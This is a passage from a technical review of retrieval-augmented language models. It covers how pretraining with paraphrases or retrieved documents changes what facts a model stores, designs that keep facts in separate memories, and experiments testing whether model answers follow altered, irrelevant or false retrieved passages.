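This effect is hard to study with real retrievers because researchers can't control how often the retrievers find something useful. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, used paraphrases instead. They took the most visited tenth of English Wikipedia's articles, about 400 million words, and had the language model Mistral 7B reword the text as freely as it could without changing the meaning. During pretraining, their models filled in hidden words in the original text while an encoder supplied the complete paraphrase. For example, if the original was "Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026" with the name hidden, the paraphrase might be "In July 2026 the premiership passed to Andy Burnham".

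The paraphrases had to keep the facts but change the wording, or the models could have copied whole sentences. The average similarity between a text and its paraphrase was 0.88, where 1 means identical in meaning. BLEU, which measures shared runs of words, averaged 13%, or 7% with names and digits removed. A model could therefore usually find a missing name in the paraphrase, but it had to work out where the name belonged.

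Samuel and colleagues trained models with 9, 28 and 98 million parameters, each with and without paraphrases. At the largest size they also trained two models with noise, replacing the paraphrase with a random passage 25% or 50% of the time. They then tested all the models without any retrieved text.

Their main test of factual recall was T-REx, a set of short statements from Wikipedia with one word missing. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank. For each statement, a model gets 1 if the correct word is its top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on. These values are then averaged and, here, multiplied by 100.

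Disconnecting the encoder also disrupts the model, because every layer takes input from it. Samuel and colleagues replaced each connection with a linear layer, which can do little more than one matrix multiplication, and trained only these layers while the rest of the model stayed frozen. The 98-million-parameter model scored 31.4 on T-REx without this patch and 41.5 with it, so an unpatched test would have greatly exaggerated the loss of facts. To check whether the patch itself added knowledge, they also fitted it to the model that had never used retrieval. That model's score rose only from 53.6 to 53.8.

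The table gives the results for the 98-million-parameter models.

| Test, without retrieved text | Pretrained without retrieval | Paraphrases, 50% noise | Paraphrases, 25% noise | Paraphrases, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx facts | 53.6 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 41.5 |
| SQuAD facts | 32.1 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 15.8 |
| ConceptNet facts | 20.3 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| Parsing, from the model's internal vectors | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
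| BLiMP, choosing the grammatical sentence | 82.9 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| LAMBADA, a word that depends on a long passage | 46.0 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| GLUE, assorted language tasks after fine-tuning | 82.2 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 81.2 |

When the model was pretrained with perfect retrieval, its T-REx score fell by about a quarter and its SQuAD score by half. The T-REx result is more reliable because it covers 22,550 statements, compared with 221 for SQuAD.

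The model pretrained with paraphrases still had some knowledge of these facts. On T-REx, its top prediction was the correct word for 29.6% of the statements, compared with 42.8% for the model pretrained without retrieval. The gap was smaller for the top 100 predictions, which included the correct word for 85.8% of the statements, compared with 88.7%. Both models could usually narrow the answer down to plausible words, perhaps by recognising that a statement needed a city or an occupation, but the model pretrained with paraphrases was worse at choosing the right one.

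Meanwhile, the model's score on a parsing test improved slightly, by about two points. The test measures how well a simple classifier can recover the grammatical links between words from the model's internal vectors. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model used the capacity it saved on facts to learn syntax. The improvement also makes it unlikely that removing the encoder simply damaged the whole model, since that should have lowered the parsing score too.

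Relying on the paraphrases lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 46.0% to 37.5%. This benchmark tests whether a model can predict a missing word that a reader can work out only from a long passage, such as the name of a character mentioned several sentences earlier. Samuel and colleagues argue that the model had relied on the encoder to connect distant parts of a text. To test this, they reconnected the encoder and gave it the same passage without the answer. Accuracy recovered to only 40.9%, so their explanation accounts for less than half of the loss at this size.

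Replacing some of the paraphrases with random passages brought the models closer to ordinary pretraining. With half of them replaced, the T-REx score recovered about 60% of the drop, and the score was very similar with only a quarter replaced. Samuel and colleagues conclude that a weak retriever does no general harm in pretraining. By the same evidence, a weak retriever does less than a good one to keep facts out of the weights.

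It is unclear how the effect would change in larger models. Samuel and colleagues report that the separation between linguistic and factual knowledge grows with size, but only some of their scores support this. The loss on SQuAD facts rose from 4 points in the smallest model to 16 in the largest, and the gain in parsing also grew. On T-REx, however, the smallest model lost the most, 16 points, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two. All the models were tiny by current standards and were trained only on English Wikipedia, which is unusually dense in facts. The researchers warn that the pattern could be weaker with ordinary web text and could change in models with billions of parameters.

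### Why RETRO lost so little

Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO with retrieval turned off predicted text only slightly worse than a parametric model. InstructRetro, a later and larger model based on the same design, also performed almost as well without its retrieval encoder. These results suggest that RETRO learned most of what a parametric model learns and used the retrieved documents as an extra source.

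However, the two studies measured different things. Borgeaud and colleagues mainly compared how well the models predicted text on average over whole web pages. Most tokens on those pages are not facts, so a model could store many fewer names and dates with little effect on the average. They reported a closed-book score on Natural Questions for the parametric model but not for RETRO with retrieval turned off. We therefore can't tell from the similar averages how many facts RETRO had stored.

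RETRO's writing samples show that retrieval supplied specific content. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued the scene correctly when it could retrieve copies of the play. Without retrieval, it wrote grammatical but invented dialogue, in which Francisco kept repeating "Approach me not". There is no sample from the parametric model, so the samples can't show whether RETRO had stored less of the play in its weights than that model had.

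Even with the same test, RETRO would probably have lost less than the Oslo models because the documents it retrieved were less useful. The Oslo models had a restatement of the passage they were completing, whereas RETRO's frozen retriever searched with the preceding chunk, so a result could be on the right topic without containing the next fact. Retrieval gave the largest RETRO model no advantage on a collection of mathematics problems or on one of technical chat, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved passages were unhelpful there.

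RETRO's design also made it easier for the model to predict text without retrieved documents. The first chunk of every training sequence had no neighbours, so the model was regularly trained to predict without them. Only some of its layers could attend to the neighbours, while every layer of the Oslo models could attend to the paraphrase.

One retrofitting experiment shows that RETRO's weights could become dependent on retrieval. When Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to a model already trained without it and then trained all the weights, the model's performance without retrieval got worse. Freezing the original weights prevented this because it left the original model intact. The result concerns retrofitting, but it agrees with the Oslo finding that training with documents can weaken a model's ability to predict without them.

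Size may also explain some of the difference. The RETRO models had between 172 million and 7.5 billion parameters and trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so they could store more facts, and common facts probably appeared many times in training, often without a helpful document. No experiment has varied both retrieval quality and model size, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Leaving facts out of the training objective

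A developer can also reduce memorisation directly by not training the model to predict facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using a design now called the limited-memory language model, or LMLM. The design stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769".

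To build the database, GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers used the results to train a smaller model that marked the rest of a three-billion-token Wikipedia collection. This produced 54.6 million triples. In the training text, each marked fact follows a lookup that names the entity and the relation. The model learns to write the lookup and to continue the sentence after the answer, but the training objective leaves out the tokens of the answer itself:

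loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside the set M

where M contains the positions of the retrieved values. The model can read "15 August 1769" in its context, but it gets no training signal for predicting the date. When it writes text later, the system runs each lookup, finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value.

In Co-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues replaced the written lookups with vectors. When the model produces a marker for an upcoming fact, the system uses the model's internal vector at that point as the search query and inserts the best-matching phrase from its store. A second training objective teaches the model to search by bringing this vector close to the vector of a question that the phrase answers. The store can hold any short phrase, not only facts that fit a triple, and has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

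Both teams compared their models with standard models trained on the same text, then turned off the database to see how much the weights held without it. T-REx scores here are the percentage of statements completed correctly, so they can't be compared with the mean reciprocal ranks from Oslo. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

| Model and training text | Test | Standard model | With the database | Database off |
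|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382 million parameters, Wikipedia | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, Wikipedia | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| | TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| | FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, web pages | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

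Without their databases, all three models scored 13 to 19 points lower than the standard models on T-REx. The effect therefore also occurs in models that predict the next token, in models nearly four times as large as the biggest Oslo model, and in models trained on web pages.

On FactScore, however, both versions of Co-LMLM beat the standard model even with the database off. This is possibly because the test rewards precision, so a model that makes fewer specific claims in a biography can score higher even if it stores fewer facts.

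The database-off test may also underestimate how many facts these models store in their weights. Feldman and colleagues turned off retrieval by preventing the model from producing the marker that starts a lookup. The model then had to write the facts itself, but its training had never required it to do this for marked facts. Samuel and colleagues used their patch to correct for a similar problem, but neither LMLM team made such a correction.

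As further evidence, Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about fictitious people and tracked how well the models predicted the answers during training. A model with the usual objective quickly learned to predict the answers, but one whose objective left them out did not. However, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, and Co-LMLM still completed more than a quarter of the T-REx statements without its store. The annotation is bound to miss some facts, and unmarked text can imply a fact that is marked elsewhere.

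Neither design seems to share the Oslo models' weakness in general language understanding. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues found that their models did about as well as standard models on several tests of it. This may be because a lookup returns only one short phrase, so the model still has to interpret the rest of the passage by itself. A full paraphrase can leave the model much less to interpret.

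Separating facts from the weights also creates new sources of error. An LMLM lookup uses extra tokens and works only for facts that fit a triple. On T-REx, an ordinary GPT-2 model given four relevant Wikipedia articles with each statement scored 75.8%, while an LMLM of the same size scored 58.7%, although the LMLM did better on FactScore. Co-LMLM often fails to search when it should, and forcing it to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its remaining errors on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, came from retrieving the wrong phrase.

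### Moving facts into other weights

Other designs also have a separate memory but store the facts as weights instead of text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) combine a small core model with a large bank of extra weights. They grouped 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into 16 smaller ones until they had 65,536 clusters at the fourth level. Each cluster can have its own block of weights. For each document or question, the system finds the closest cluster at every level and adds the matching blocks to the core model.

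If a block at level l has sₗ weights, the model uses s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ memory weights at a time, while the whole bank contains

16s₁ + 16²s₂ + 16³s₃ + 16⁴s₄

A bank can therefore be very large without adding much to the weights in use. In one comparison, adding small blocks at the fourth level increased the bank from 4.6 to 18.7 billion weights but hardly changed the number of weights in use. Average accuracy on tests of specific knowledge rose from 39.1% to 40.1%.

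The blocks help most with rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements and grouped the elements by how often they appeared in the training text. On the rarest group, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time, compared with 83% when it had about 10% more weights from the memory bank. The researchers argue that unrelated documents keep changing an ordinary model's weights and so overwrite rare facts, while only documents on similar topics change a given block.

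This shows that the blocks hold facts the core model would otherwise have missed, but not that the core model stores fewer facts. In several of the experiments, the researchers pretrained the core model in the ordinary way and then froze it while they trained the memory, so its weights held exactly as many facts as before.

The same is true of MLP Memory, a system that replaces a datastore with a neural network. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, trained a separate network to imitate the retriever in kNN-LM. The network predicts the retriever's probabilities directly, without searching. Its training objective combines two terms:

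loss = α × KL(p_kNN ‖ p_memory) + (1 − α) × (− log p_memory(next token))

The first term moves the network's probabilities towards the retriever's, and the second trains it to predict the next token as usual. With α at 0.4, the network learns from both. To generate text, the system mixes the network's predictions with those of an unchanged language model, as kNN-LM does with its retriever.

A datastore of about 40 terabytes for five billion tokens becomes a 4-gigabyte network with one billion parameters. The system produced its first token 2.5 times as fast as one that retrieved five documents and 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. It never searches the original collection, so its speed doesn't depend on the collection's size. Adding the network raised scores on five question-answering tests by an average of 12.3% relative to Mistral-7B alone.

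Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, applied the same principle to a memory with up to 6.9 billion parameters, this time a transformer. Its training targets came from searches over 207 billion tokens. When they attached it to Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the average score on 17 tests rose from 29.9 to 37.3. Pythia-12B, which has many more parameters than the model and memory combined, scored 37.2.

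The memory in that comparison is itself a complete language model. Wei and colleagues started it from the weights of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.3 on the same tests on its own, and then trained it on another 300 billion tokens. Much of the gain over Pythia-410M therefore probably comes from adding a much larger model. A comparison at equal total size better shows what the separate memory adds. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with a 1.4-billion-parameter memory scored 34.4, while a single 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 33.9.

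The training objective seems to matter for specialised subjects. Wei and colleagues trained two networks of equal size on biology data, using the same amount of computation, and attached each to the same small language model. The network trained to imitate a retriever scored 23.2 on a biology test, while the one trained only on next-token prediction scored 13.0. On a law test the difference was much smaller, 30.8 against 29.1.

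### What it takes to change or delete a fact

Where a design puts its facts determines how easily a developer can correct them. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Form of the separate facts | Changing a fact | Deleting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Text triples | Edit the value | Remove the triple |
| Co-LMLM | Short phrases of text, found by vector | Edit the phrase | Remove every entry that states the fact |
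| Hierarchical memories | Blocks of weights, one per topic cluster | Retrain the relevant blocks | Remove or retrain whole blocks |
| MLP Memory and Memory Decoder | One separate network | Retrain the network | Retrain or remove the network |

The text stores are the easiest to inspect, because a person can read an entry and see what the system will insert. Adding new documents to Co-LMLM requires marking their facts and running the text through the model once. But the search vectors come from the model's internal state, so further training can make existing entries harder to find. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the store after fine-tuning.

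Pouransari and colleagues propose that a developer could remove or edit data by deleting or updating the blocks linked to it. But the smallest clusters average about 49,000 documents each, so deleting one block would remove much more than a single fact. The same fact can also appear in documents on other topics and be stored in higher-level blocks and the core model.

With Memory Decoder, a developer can easily replace a memory for one subject with a memory for another. Wei and colleagues trained separate memories for biology, law and finance and used each with language models of several sizes without retraining those models. Correcting a single fact is much harder, because no single part of the network corresponds to it. Training each memory took as much computation as training an eight-billion-parameter model for one pass through the subject's text. Adapting a memory to a model family with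 a different vocabulary took another 20% of that computation.

Imitating a retriever also makes it easier to recover training text from the weights. Wei and colleagues gave their biology memory the first eight tokens of an answer from its training data and checked whether it would reproduce the next 16 exactly. It did so in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same data by next-token prediction. When they hid a four-word phrase, the memory supplied it 56.5% of the time and the other model 22.6%. Wei and colleagues present this as better traceability to the training data, but it is a disadvantage for a developer who has to delete private text.

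The best evidence that deleting entries from a text store works comes from TOFU, a test with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each. Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not then distinguish their model's answers about the removed authors from those of a model never trained on them, and their model's other abilities were unaffected. NPO, which changes a model's weights to remove information, reduced the model's general performance. Feldman and colleagues got a similar result with Co-LMLM.

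TOFU is an easy case for these systems, however. The authors it covers are fictional, so the models could not have learned about them in pretraining, and Zhao and colleagues ran the test on an existing pretrained Llama model, not on one of the LMLMs they had pretrained themselves. A real person may appear in thousands of documents, and the annotation may have missed some of the facts in them. REALM kept answering "Thatcher" after its datastore had changed, and RETRO was trained on the same collection that supplied its datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested combining deletion from the datastore with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much the weights can reveal about any one piece of training data.

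## Do the model's answers follow the retrieved text?

A language model trained to read retrieved documents usually answers from them, even when they contradict the knowledge stored in its parameters, so errors in the documents can carry over into its answers. It is less certain that pretraining with retrieval causes this, because fine-tuning with documents has the same effect. In a matched experiment from 2023, pretraining on related documents raised the score for following an altered passage from about 40% to 42–46%.

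### True, supported and caused

People often call an answer "grounded" when it is true, when the retrieved document supports it, or when the document caused the model to give it. An answer can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

| What happens | True | Supported | Caused by the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report names Burnham, and the model takes the name from it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
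| A report names Burnham, but the model would have produced the name anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| An altered report names Starmer, and the model repeats it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A history of the office mentions Starmer in passing, and the model picks up the name | No | No | Yes |

Comparing a model's answer with an answer key shows only whether the answer is correct. Even if the retrieved passage supports the answer, the model might have given the same answer without it. The only way to find out whether the passage caused the answer is to change the passage and run the model again.

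Citations also don't show that a model used the documents it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model may answer from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever passage contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and estimated that it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their tests, which supplied documents only at inference.

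In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control that was missing from that estimate. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model pretrained without a retriever, five passages per question and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article on him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still among the passages.

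The citation moved in this way for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and for none when the four words were absent. Another version of the test planted the words in a passage the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved for 12.8% to 14.7% of claims on Natural Questions, so the extra training had not made citations more reliable. The experiment shows that shared wording can determine which passage the model cites, but since the answer stayed the same, it doesn't show where the answer came from.

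### RETRO and GPT with matched training

Wang and colleagues also compared the factual accuracy of their matched RETRO and GPT models, which had the same decoder design and training schedule. Both models trained on a corpus of 330 billion tokens from 15 English collections, which RETRO also searched. The match is imperfect because RETRO has 1.5 billion parameters and took 13,440 GPU hours to train, while GPT has 1.3 billion and took 12,000.

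Both models then continued prompts from FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that compares generated text with reference passages from Wikipedia. Some prompts are true statements and others are false. The benchmark reports the percentage of generations that name a person, place or other entity absent from the reference, and the percentage that a separate model judges to be implied by the reference.

| Decoding and prompts | Entity errors, GPT | Entity errors, RETRO | Supported, GPT | Supported, RETRO |
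|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, true prompts | 39.87 | 37.42 | 12.91 | 16.66 |
| Greedy, false prompts | 45.02 | 42.45 | 8.75 | 10.88 |
| Sampling, true prompts | 52.42 | 52.14 | 2.93 | 3.11 |
| Sampling, false prompts | 56.82 | 56.75 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

RETRO's advantage was modest with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. It almost disappeared with sampling, which here drew at random from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. One possible reason is that a random draw can pick a wrong name even when a retrieved document has made the right one more probable, and the model then continues from the mistake.

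A sentence counts as "supported" if the benchmark's own reference passages support it, whether or not the passages RETRO retrieved do. A sentence can therefore be supported when RETRO found nothing useful, or unsupported when it accurately repeats a retrieved passage on a point the reference passages don't cover. This makes the scores closer to a test of truth than of grounding. In this test RETRO also searched only Wikipedia, and only once every 64 tokens, so by the end of each chunk it was using documents retrieved for earlier text.

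The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining with retrieval. RETRO had retrieved documents during both pretraining and the test, and GPT had them in neither, so the gain could come entirely from having Wikipedia available during the test.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models had to pick the true answer from several options. RETRO chose correctly 23.9% of the time and GPT 22.2%. With a plainer prompt, the figures were 24.8% and 23.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that documents can't help with some of the questions, such as "Are all dogs dogs?"

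Their experiment on toxic language doesn't test factual accuracy, but it gives better evidence that the retrieved documents affect what RETRO writes. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and counted the prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. The figure was 37% for GPT and 40% for RETRO with its usual datastore. When they replaced that datastore with Wikipedia, whose retrieved passages were less toxic, RETRO's figure fell to 35%, below GPT's. RETRO's weights were the same in both runs, so the change, though small, must come from the documents.

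### What Atlas found for exam questions

Izacard and colleagues pretrained Atlas with retrieval and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Atlas answered 55% of questions correctly when none of the passages it retrieved contained the text of the correct option. Accuracy rose with the number of times that text appeared, reaching 77% when it appeared more than 15 times.

This pattern would appear if Atlas took its answers from the passages, but other explanations also fit. A fact that appears on many web pages is easy to retrieve, and it was probably also common in the text used to train T5, Atlas's language model, before the retriever was added. Questions about such facts may also be easier. A short, common option such as "oxygen" will appear in many passages whether or not they are relevant to the question. In each case, accuracy would rise with the number of appearances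 even if the model did not use the passages. The 55% accuracy is also well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so Atlas was getting many answers from its weights, by elimination, or from passages that helped without containing the option's exact words.

Izacard and colleagues also read the passages for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 26% of the questions, a passage contained everything needed to answer. For another 44%, the passages had some useful background, such as the context of a quotation or a figure that narrowed the choice. For 28%, they found nothing that obviously made the question easier. The remaining question (2%) appeared word for word in a passage with its answer.

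Those 14 questions without obvious help show that a model with a retriever can answer correctly without relying on a document. For the other 36, we know only that useful passages were available. Izacard and colleagues did not compare these questions with ones that Atlas got wrong, whose passages might have been just as useful. They reran the test without passages that nearly repeated an exam question, and the overall score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. But they did not remove the other helpful passages to see which answers changed.

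### Changing the name in the passage

The usual causal test replaces the answer in a passage with a different one, as in the example of Einstein's altered birth date. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automates this test. Its program finds a question whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage with another, usually of the same type. For example, it changes a passage about the First World War to state that the United States declared war on Taiwan. If a model is asked whom the United States fought and still answers "Germany", it has not followed the passage.

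Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substituted answer to 50 and some other answer to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The formula leaves out the other 30 answers, but such answers matter in practice. When a passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of *El Pollo Loco*, one model answered "the oiled bird", which is neither the substituted answer nor the right one, "The Crazy Chicken".

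Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of T5, which Google had pretrained without retrieval. They fine-tuned these models to answer questions from one retrieved passage. A version fine-tuned on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer to more than half of the questions. It gave the original answer to up to 20% of questions, and a version fine-tuned on questions about news did so for up to 75%.

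Much of this resistance came from fine-tuning. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the Natural Questions training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. T5's pretraining text covered both kinds of subject, so the ratio should have been substantial on both if facts from pretraining were the main obstacle. The ratio on training questions also rose with model size, from below 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. The largest models also had higher ratios on the new questions.

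The passages used in training also had a strong effect. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, the models learned to rely less on the passage. Models trained on passages that always contained the answer rarely answered from memory instead. These results come from fine-tuning, but models could also learn to rely less on retrieved text during pretraining if the retriever often returns useless passages.

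Longpre and colleagues also tested a reader that can only select words from the passage, as REALM's does when it answers questions. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero because it could not give a remembered answer that was missing from the passage. But on questions it had previously answered correctly, it selected neither the original nor the substituted answer at least 15% of the time. Restricting answers to words from the passage therefore does not ensure that the passage supports them.

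### The same test on Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied this kind of test to Atlas, a model pretrained with retrieval and then fine-tuned on Natural Questions. They used about 1,250 questions that Atlas could answer correctly both with and without a document, gave it a one-sentence passage for each, and swapped the answer for another of the same kind. They measured

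Y = log [ P(substituted answer) / P(true answer) ]

and compared Y before and after the swap. Atlas showed a strong tendency to copy the substituted answer. Because it could answer all these questions without a document, taking the passage away would have changed none of its answers, and a test based on removal would have wrongly suggested that Atlas made no use of the text.

The table shows how Atlas answered "What is the capital of Sweden?" with different one-sentence passages, all of which mention the year 1634.

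| What the passage states | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital (the unaltered fact) | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan has been the capital, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became well known, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |

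Atlas was right not to use the sentence about Italy, which is irrelevant to the question. But the last sentence does not describe Milan as a capital, and Atlas still answered "Milan" with near certainty. The passage caused this answer but did not support it. Other models make the same kind of error. According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that language models often output a plausible name from a passage even after an edit removed the passage's support for it.

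To see how Atlas decides, Farahani and Johansson ran it once with the original passage and once with the altered one. They then repeated the run on the original passage, but inserted some of the internal vectors from the altered run, and measured how far this alone moved Y:

indirect effect = Y(original passage, with vectors from the altered run) − Y(original passage)

Only the vectors at the position of the answer ("Milan") had much effect. Farahani and Johansson also added noise to the words for the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital of") and then restored the clean vectors layer by layer. The subject and relation mattered most in the early layers, and the answer mattered more in later ones. The researchers conclude that Atlas first uses the subject and relation to check whether the passage is relevant, and then copies the answer. The example of Milan being well known in Sweden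 suggests that the relevance check can be crude.

Atlas seems more likely to follow altered passages than the T5 models that Longpre and colleagues tested, but the questions, passages and fine-tuning all differed. Farahani and Johansson did not test a version of Atlas pretrained without retrieval, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary language models given documents in the prompt would behave the same way.

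### Does pretraining make the difference?

In *In-context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison, although with a simpler design than RETRO or Atlas. They pretrained models from scratch on the same 306 billion tokens of web text for the same number of steps and varied only which documents appeared together in the input. The standard model received random documents one after another. A second model, kNN, received each document with the documents a retriever found most similar to it. The researchers describe this as retrieval-augmented pretraining like REALM's.

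The drawback of kNN is that it keeps retrieving documents that resemble many others, so the model trains on less varied text in the same number of steps. Shi and colleagues' own method avoids this by linking similar documents into one long path that visits each document only once, then cutting the path into inputs of 8,192 tokens.

NQ-Swap measures how often a model gives the altered answer, using Longpre and colleagues' substitutions. The other columns show exact-match scores on unaltered Natural Questions, without documents and with ten retrieved passages.

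| Documents seen together in pretraining | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.6 | 17.0 | 28.5 |
| Each with its retrieved neighbours (kNN) | 42.1 | 13.5 | 20.1 |
| Related documents in sequence | 45.8 | 17.0 | 32.2 |

Training on either kind of related document made the model follow altered passages more often and improved its score on MemoTrap, another test of conflicts with parametric knowledge. But the kNN model was much worse at answering ordinary questions from passages. Its closed-book score was also lower, so it may have followed the altered passages partly because its weights stored less conflicting knowledge, and not because it read better. The model trained on related documents in sequence matched the standard model without documents and beat it with them, so better reading more likely explains why it followed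 the altered passages.

This is direct evidence that the documents a model sees in pretraining can affect how closely it later follows text. But the gains of 2.5 and 6.2 points are moderate, and even the best model gave the altered answer less than half the time. Shi and colleagues found the documents before training began and put them in the ordinary input, so their experiment doesn't show whether a separate reading component like RETRO's, or a retriever trained along with the model, would have a larger effect.

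### Irrelevant documents

A model that follows its documents also needs to recognise when they don't answer the question. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso et al., 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 correctly named Yale as the university George H. W. Bush attended, but answered "Texas A&M University" when given a retrieved passage about his presidential library, which stands on that university's campus. Retrieval helped with a question about the little-known novelist Ellen Litman, where the model wrongly answered "Stanford" on its own but correctly answered the University of Pittsburgh when given the right passage. Over 14,837 questions, retrieval helped most with rarely mentioned facts and could reduce accuracy on well-known ones. Using retrieval selectively, according to how common the subject and relation were, improved accuracy by up to 10.1%. All these models received documents only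 at inference.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports larger losses, again with passages added only at test time. On questions that a model with seven billion parameters had answered correctly without documents, accuracy fell by 51.2 points with ordinary search results. It fell by 41.6 points even with passages chosen because they contained the answer. On the other questions, ordinary results raised it by 8.0 points. Since the model had known the answer to only 18.5% of all questions, the overall change was

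0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

The loss on known questions partly results from how the researchers selected them. The model scored 100% on them by definition, so any change in its answers could only lower the score. Exact match also counts a right answer as wrong if it is worded differently. Even so, a drop of more than 40 points with good passages is too large to dismiss.

Models don't always follow the documents they are given, though. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when a passage contradicted the knowledge stored in a model's weights, the model relied on that knowledge more often as the surrounding text grew longer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises other work in which models relied on their weights for well-known facts and on documents when they were less confident. Both papers concern documents supplied at inference. Whether a model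 follows a passage therefore depends on the fact and on the amount of text, as well as on how the model was trained.

Training with documents could teach a model to ignore useless ones, but only if the training includes some. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, retrieved documents from a model's own pretraining data at inference, which raised its score from 30.8 to 40.0 on their main measure. They then trained the component that writes the answers on documents that were always relevant. It learned to rely on whatever documents it received, so it did badly unless a separate classifier first filtered out questions the system could not answer.

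Longpre and colleagues found that training on reliable passages makes a model follow the text, and the result from Kusuma and colleagues shows the drawback. Pretraining with a real retriever exposes the model to both good and bad passages, and Farahani and Johansson suggest that this is how Atlas learned to fall back on its weights when a passage is poor. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of the same benefit in RETRO. When they put RETRO's retrieved text in front of GPT's input without further training, GPT's accuracy on a sentence-completion test fell to about the level of guessing, whereas RETRO could use the same kind of text without such a drop.

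### False documents

In Longpre and colleagues' test, the desired answer is "Taiwan". This answer is grounded, because the passage supports it and caused the model to give it, but it is false.

A false document and a genuine update can look alike to the model. If a model's weights favour Starmer and a report correctly names Burnham as prime minister, the model gives the right answer by following the report. If the report instead names some other politician, the conflict with the weights is the same, and a model that followed the first report will probably follow this one too. A model that always kept to its weights would resist the false report but miss the real change of government. To do well in both cases, a model would need other evidence, such as the report's date, the reliability of its source, or agreement with other documents.

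Models can sometimes resist a retrieved passage that is implausible. Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, which made the passage nonsensical. On familiar questions, their T5 models still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They did so much less often on unfamiliar questions, where they had little knowledge of their own. A believable falsehood would mislead the models more easily than nonsense does.

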